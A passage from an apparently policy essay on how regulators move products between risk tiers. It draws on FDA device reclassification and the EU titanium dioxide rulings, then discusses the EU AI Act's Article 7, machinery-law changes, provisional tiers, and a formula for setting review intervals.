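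Those results came from studies that the FDA had begun ordering in 2012, four years before it changed the class. The most useful precedent in the case may be that a regulator can demand missing evidence as soon as it suspects a product's tier is too low, while the slower debate about reclassifying the product continues.

### Old devices in the right class without its duties

Other products spent decades in the strictest class without facing its main requirement, a full application for approval. Existing class III devices could not all gain approval immediately when Congress created the three classes in 1976. Congress therefore let makers of these device types, and of new devices that resembled them, use the lighter 510(k) route until the FDA called for full applications. For some types, the FDA took about 40 years to do so. From fiscal 2003 to 2007, it cleared 228 class III submissions through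 the 510(k) route, according to the Government Accountability Office.

Metal-on-metal hip replacements, in which both the ball and the socket are metal, were among them. The maker of the ASR XL, the implant that shed metal particles, recalled it in 2010. In January 2013 the FDA proposed requiring full applications for such hips, and it imposed the requirement in February 2016. It appears not to have approved any metal-on-metal total hip replacement since.

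The law already put these implants in class III as high-risk devices, but there was no date on which their lighter treatment would end. The AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market has the same flaw, except for systems intended for public authorities, which have a deadline.

### Titanium dioxide and the evidence for a move up

Regulators were slow to move mesh to a higher tier, but moving products up sooner is risky when the evidence is weak. The EU's experience with titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and plastics, is an example.

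In 2016 France proposed that the EU classify the pigment titanium dioxide as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The following year a scientific committee of the European Chemicals Agency recommended the milder Category 2, for suspected carcinogens. The European Commission adopted that classification for certain powders, and it applied from October 2021.

The committee had relied heavily on a study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing fine particles of the pigment. Very large amounts of almost any dust can overload a rat's lungs and cause tumours, so the committee had to work out how full the lungs had been. It based this calculation on the density of single particles. But the particles tend to clump, and clumps contain gaps, so the same weight of pigment takes up more room. The rats' lungs may have been fuller than the committee calculated.

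Companies challenged the classification, and the EU's General Court annulled it in November 2022. The court found a manifest error in the committee's treatment of the study. It also held that the pigment lacked the intrinsic capacity to cause cancer that the law requires for classification, because the tumours depended on the amount of dust in the lungs. France and the Commission appealed. The classification stayed in force until the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025, by which time companies had been labelling the powders for almost four years.

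The rulings show that a regulator can spend nine years moving a product up a tier and lose the change over one number in a calculation, though they do not show that inhaling the pigment is safe. An AI regulator could face a similar challenge if it moved a system up because of tests under conditions no customer would create. It should publish its calculations early enough for opponents to find mistakes before the decision. Its choice of legal test also matters. The FDA could move mesh up because evidence of safety was missing, while the EU had to show that titanium dioxide itself had a hazardous property.

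### How the EU can change its list of high-risk uses

The AI Act gives the European Commission power to change the list of high-risk uses in Annex III without a new law. Under Article 7, the conditions differ for moves up and down:

| | Add or modify a use | Remove a use |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | The use falls in an area already on the list | The use no longer poses a significant risk |
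| Second condition | The risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed | Removal does not reduce the overall level of protection in EU law |

The Commission must consider, among other things, how widely the systems are used, what harm they have already caused, whether the people affected can avoid the outcome, and how reversible it is. Evidence of past harm supports adding a use, but the Commission can also act on potential harm.

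The first condition affects who could add the tool that ranks would-be tenants. Annex III has an area for essential private and public services, so the Commission could add tenant ranking if renting a home counts as an essential private service. Otherwise, only the EU's legislators could add it, by creating a new area. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list of uses once a year, but its first evaluation of whether to add or extend areas is due only by August 2028, and then every four years.

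Once the Commission adopts a change to the list, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object. Either can extend this to six. The Commission's power to change the list lasts until August 2029, then renews for another five years unless either institution opposes the extension.

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 7 to add uses to the high-risk list or remove them by December 2026. This is weak evidence about its willingness, because the high-risk duties have yet to start and nobody has seen how the list works in practice. Legislators have moved faster with the top tier. In July 2026 they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect less than five months later. Public anger at a visible harm probably explains the difference. A hiring tool is less likely to provoke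 such anger, because few of the people it wrongly rejects will know that it did.

### Machinery keeps its tier but changes rulebook

Legislators can also change a product's duties without changing its tier, as they did in the July 2026 amendments. An AI safety component in a machine can still be high-risk, but its duties will come from machinery law. The European Union said this change was meant to avoid overlap between the AI and machinery rules.

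The requirements the Commission must add to machinery law have to reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved to machinery law rather than dropped.

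That will be true only if the Commission finishes the work. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, and Parliament and the Council can take up to four months to object, so the Commission should adopt them by about the beginning of April. The amendments don't seem to provide a fallback if it is late, so high-risk AI in machinery would then lack specific rules, although the general machinery rules would still apply. The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 25, so a factory that gives an AI component a new purpose will have to check machinery law to see whether it has become responsible for the component. Legislators could have avoided the risk of a gap by keeping the old duties in force until the new ones applied.

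Other products may undergo a similar but more limited change. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, so that makers can skip the corresponding AI Act duties.

### Moving up is slower than moving down

In the cases above, products moved up slowly. Mesh moved to its new class four years and four months after the panel's advice, and the first compulsory labels for titanium dioxide came more than five years after France's proposal. By comparison, a De Novo request, which moves a new device down from class III, takes about nine months.

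The comparison is not quite fair, because a De Novo request concerns one new device, and its maker pays a fee, collects the evidence and wants a quick answer. A move to a higher tier usually affects a whole type of product already on sale. The companies that hold the evidence would rather wait, and their customers may depend on the product. Some of the extra time is unavoidable, but much of it comes from requiring the regulator to finish its case before anything changes.

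A provisional tier would let a regulator impose some duties on a type of system before deciding whether to move it to the high tier. If the regulator had good reason to suspect that the type belonged there, it could require a few inexpensive duties for a year or two, such as registration, incident reports and a specified test. The duties would lapse if the regulator did not confirm the move by the deadline.

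Suppose these interim duties cost a provider €50,000 a year and would prevent €625,000 of harm a year if the system is dangerous. The provider pays whether or not the system is dangerous, so the duties are worth imposing if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 50,000 / 625,000, or 8%. Moving the system up a tier costs more and is harder to reverse, so it should require stronger evidence. The regulator should also have to publish its reasons for the interim duties, because otherwise it could use them against any product it disliked.

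It seems right for the maker to carry the burden of proof for moving a product to a lower tier, since it has the data and a reason to seek the change. But the regulator should also check whether whole types of product still belong in the high tier, because a small company with a harmless product may not be able to afford the evidence for a change that would benefit all its competitors.

### Expiry dates, automatic triggers and stability

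Makers reasonably want to know that a classification will last. A company that spends three years developing a product for one tier can lose its investment if the tier changes just before launch. Frequent reviews also take staff away from examining new products.

Expiry dates can cause problems, as they did for medical devices in Europe. A 2017 EU regulation required makers of many existing devices to obtain new certificates by May 2024. Too few approved bodies were available to examine all the devices in time, so in 2023 legislators extended the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Without the extension, hospitals could have lost devices that nobody had found to be dangerous.

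A rule-maker can estimate a sensible interval from the cost of a review and the harm it prevents. Let R be the cost of reviewing one system, r the share of low-tier systems that come to belong in the high tier each year, and H the yearly harm from each system left in the wrong tier. If reviews take place every T years, a system that has changed tier waits T/2 years on average before anyone corrects it. The yearly cost per system is approximately:

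R / T + r × H × T / 2

This is lowest when:

T = √(2R / (r × H))

If a review costs €20,000, the best intervals are:

| Share that should move up each year | Harm of €250,000 a year | Harm of €1.25 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 1% | 4 years | 1.8 years |
| 5% | 1.8 years | 0.8 years |

The formula assumes that every review finds the error, and nobody yet has good figures for r or H. But because of the square root, overestimating the harm fourfold only halves the interval. Based on the table, a single expiry date for every product also looks like a mistake. A spam filter hardly needs one, while a system in a listed area such as employment could justify a review about every two years.

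Automatic triggers take less work, because they prompt a review only when a specified event occurs. A rule could reopen a classification when a provider replaces the underlying model, when the number of people affected grows tenfold, or when a court finds that the system discriminated. Compute thresholds for general-purpose models already work this way. Providers know the triggers in advance and can plan around them, though they may also stop just short of them. Triggers would not have helped much with mesh unless one was based on the number of injury reports, because the product and its use stayed the same while those reports accumulated.

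The two methods therefore work best together, with triggers for changes that a provider can see and expiry dates for those that nobody reported. For stability, a rule could extend the protection suggested for rulings on request to any honest provider whose system moves to a higher tier, and give the provider a fixed period to comply. That period should be shorter where people are getting hurt.

As with a provisional tier, a system should move to the high tier if its provider does not apply for renewal before the expiry date. If the provider applied on time and the regulator is late, the system should keep its old tier until the regulator decides, as long as the provider reports any serious incidents.
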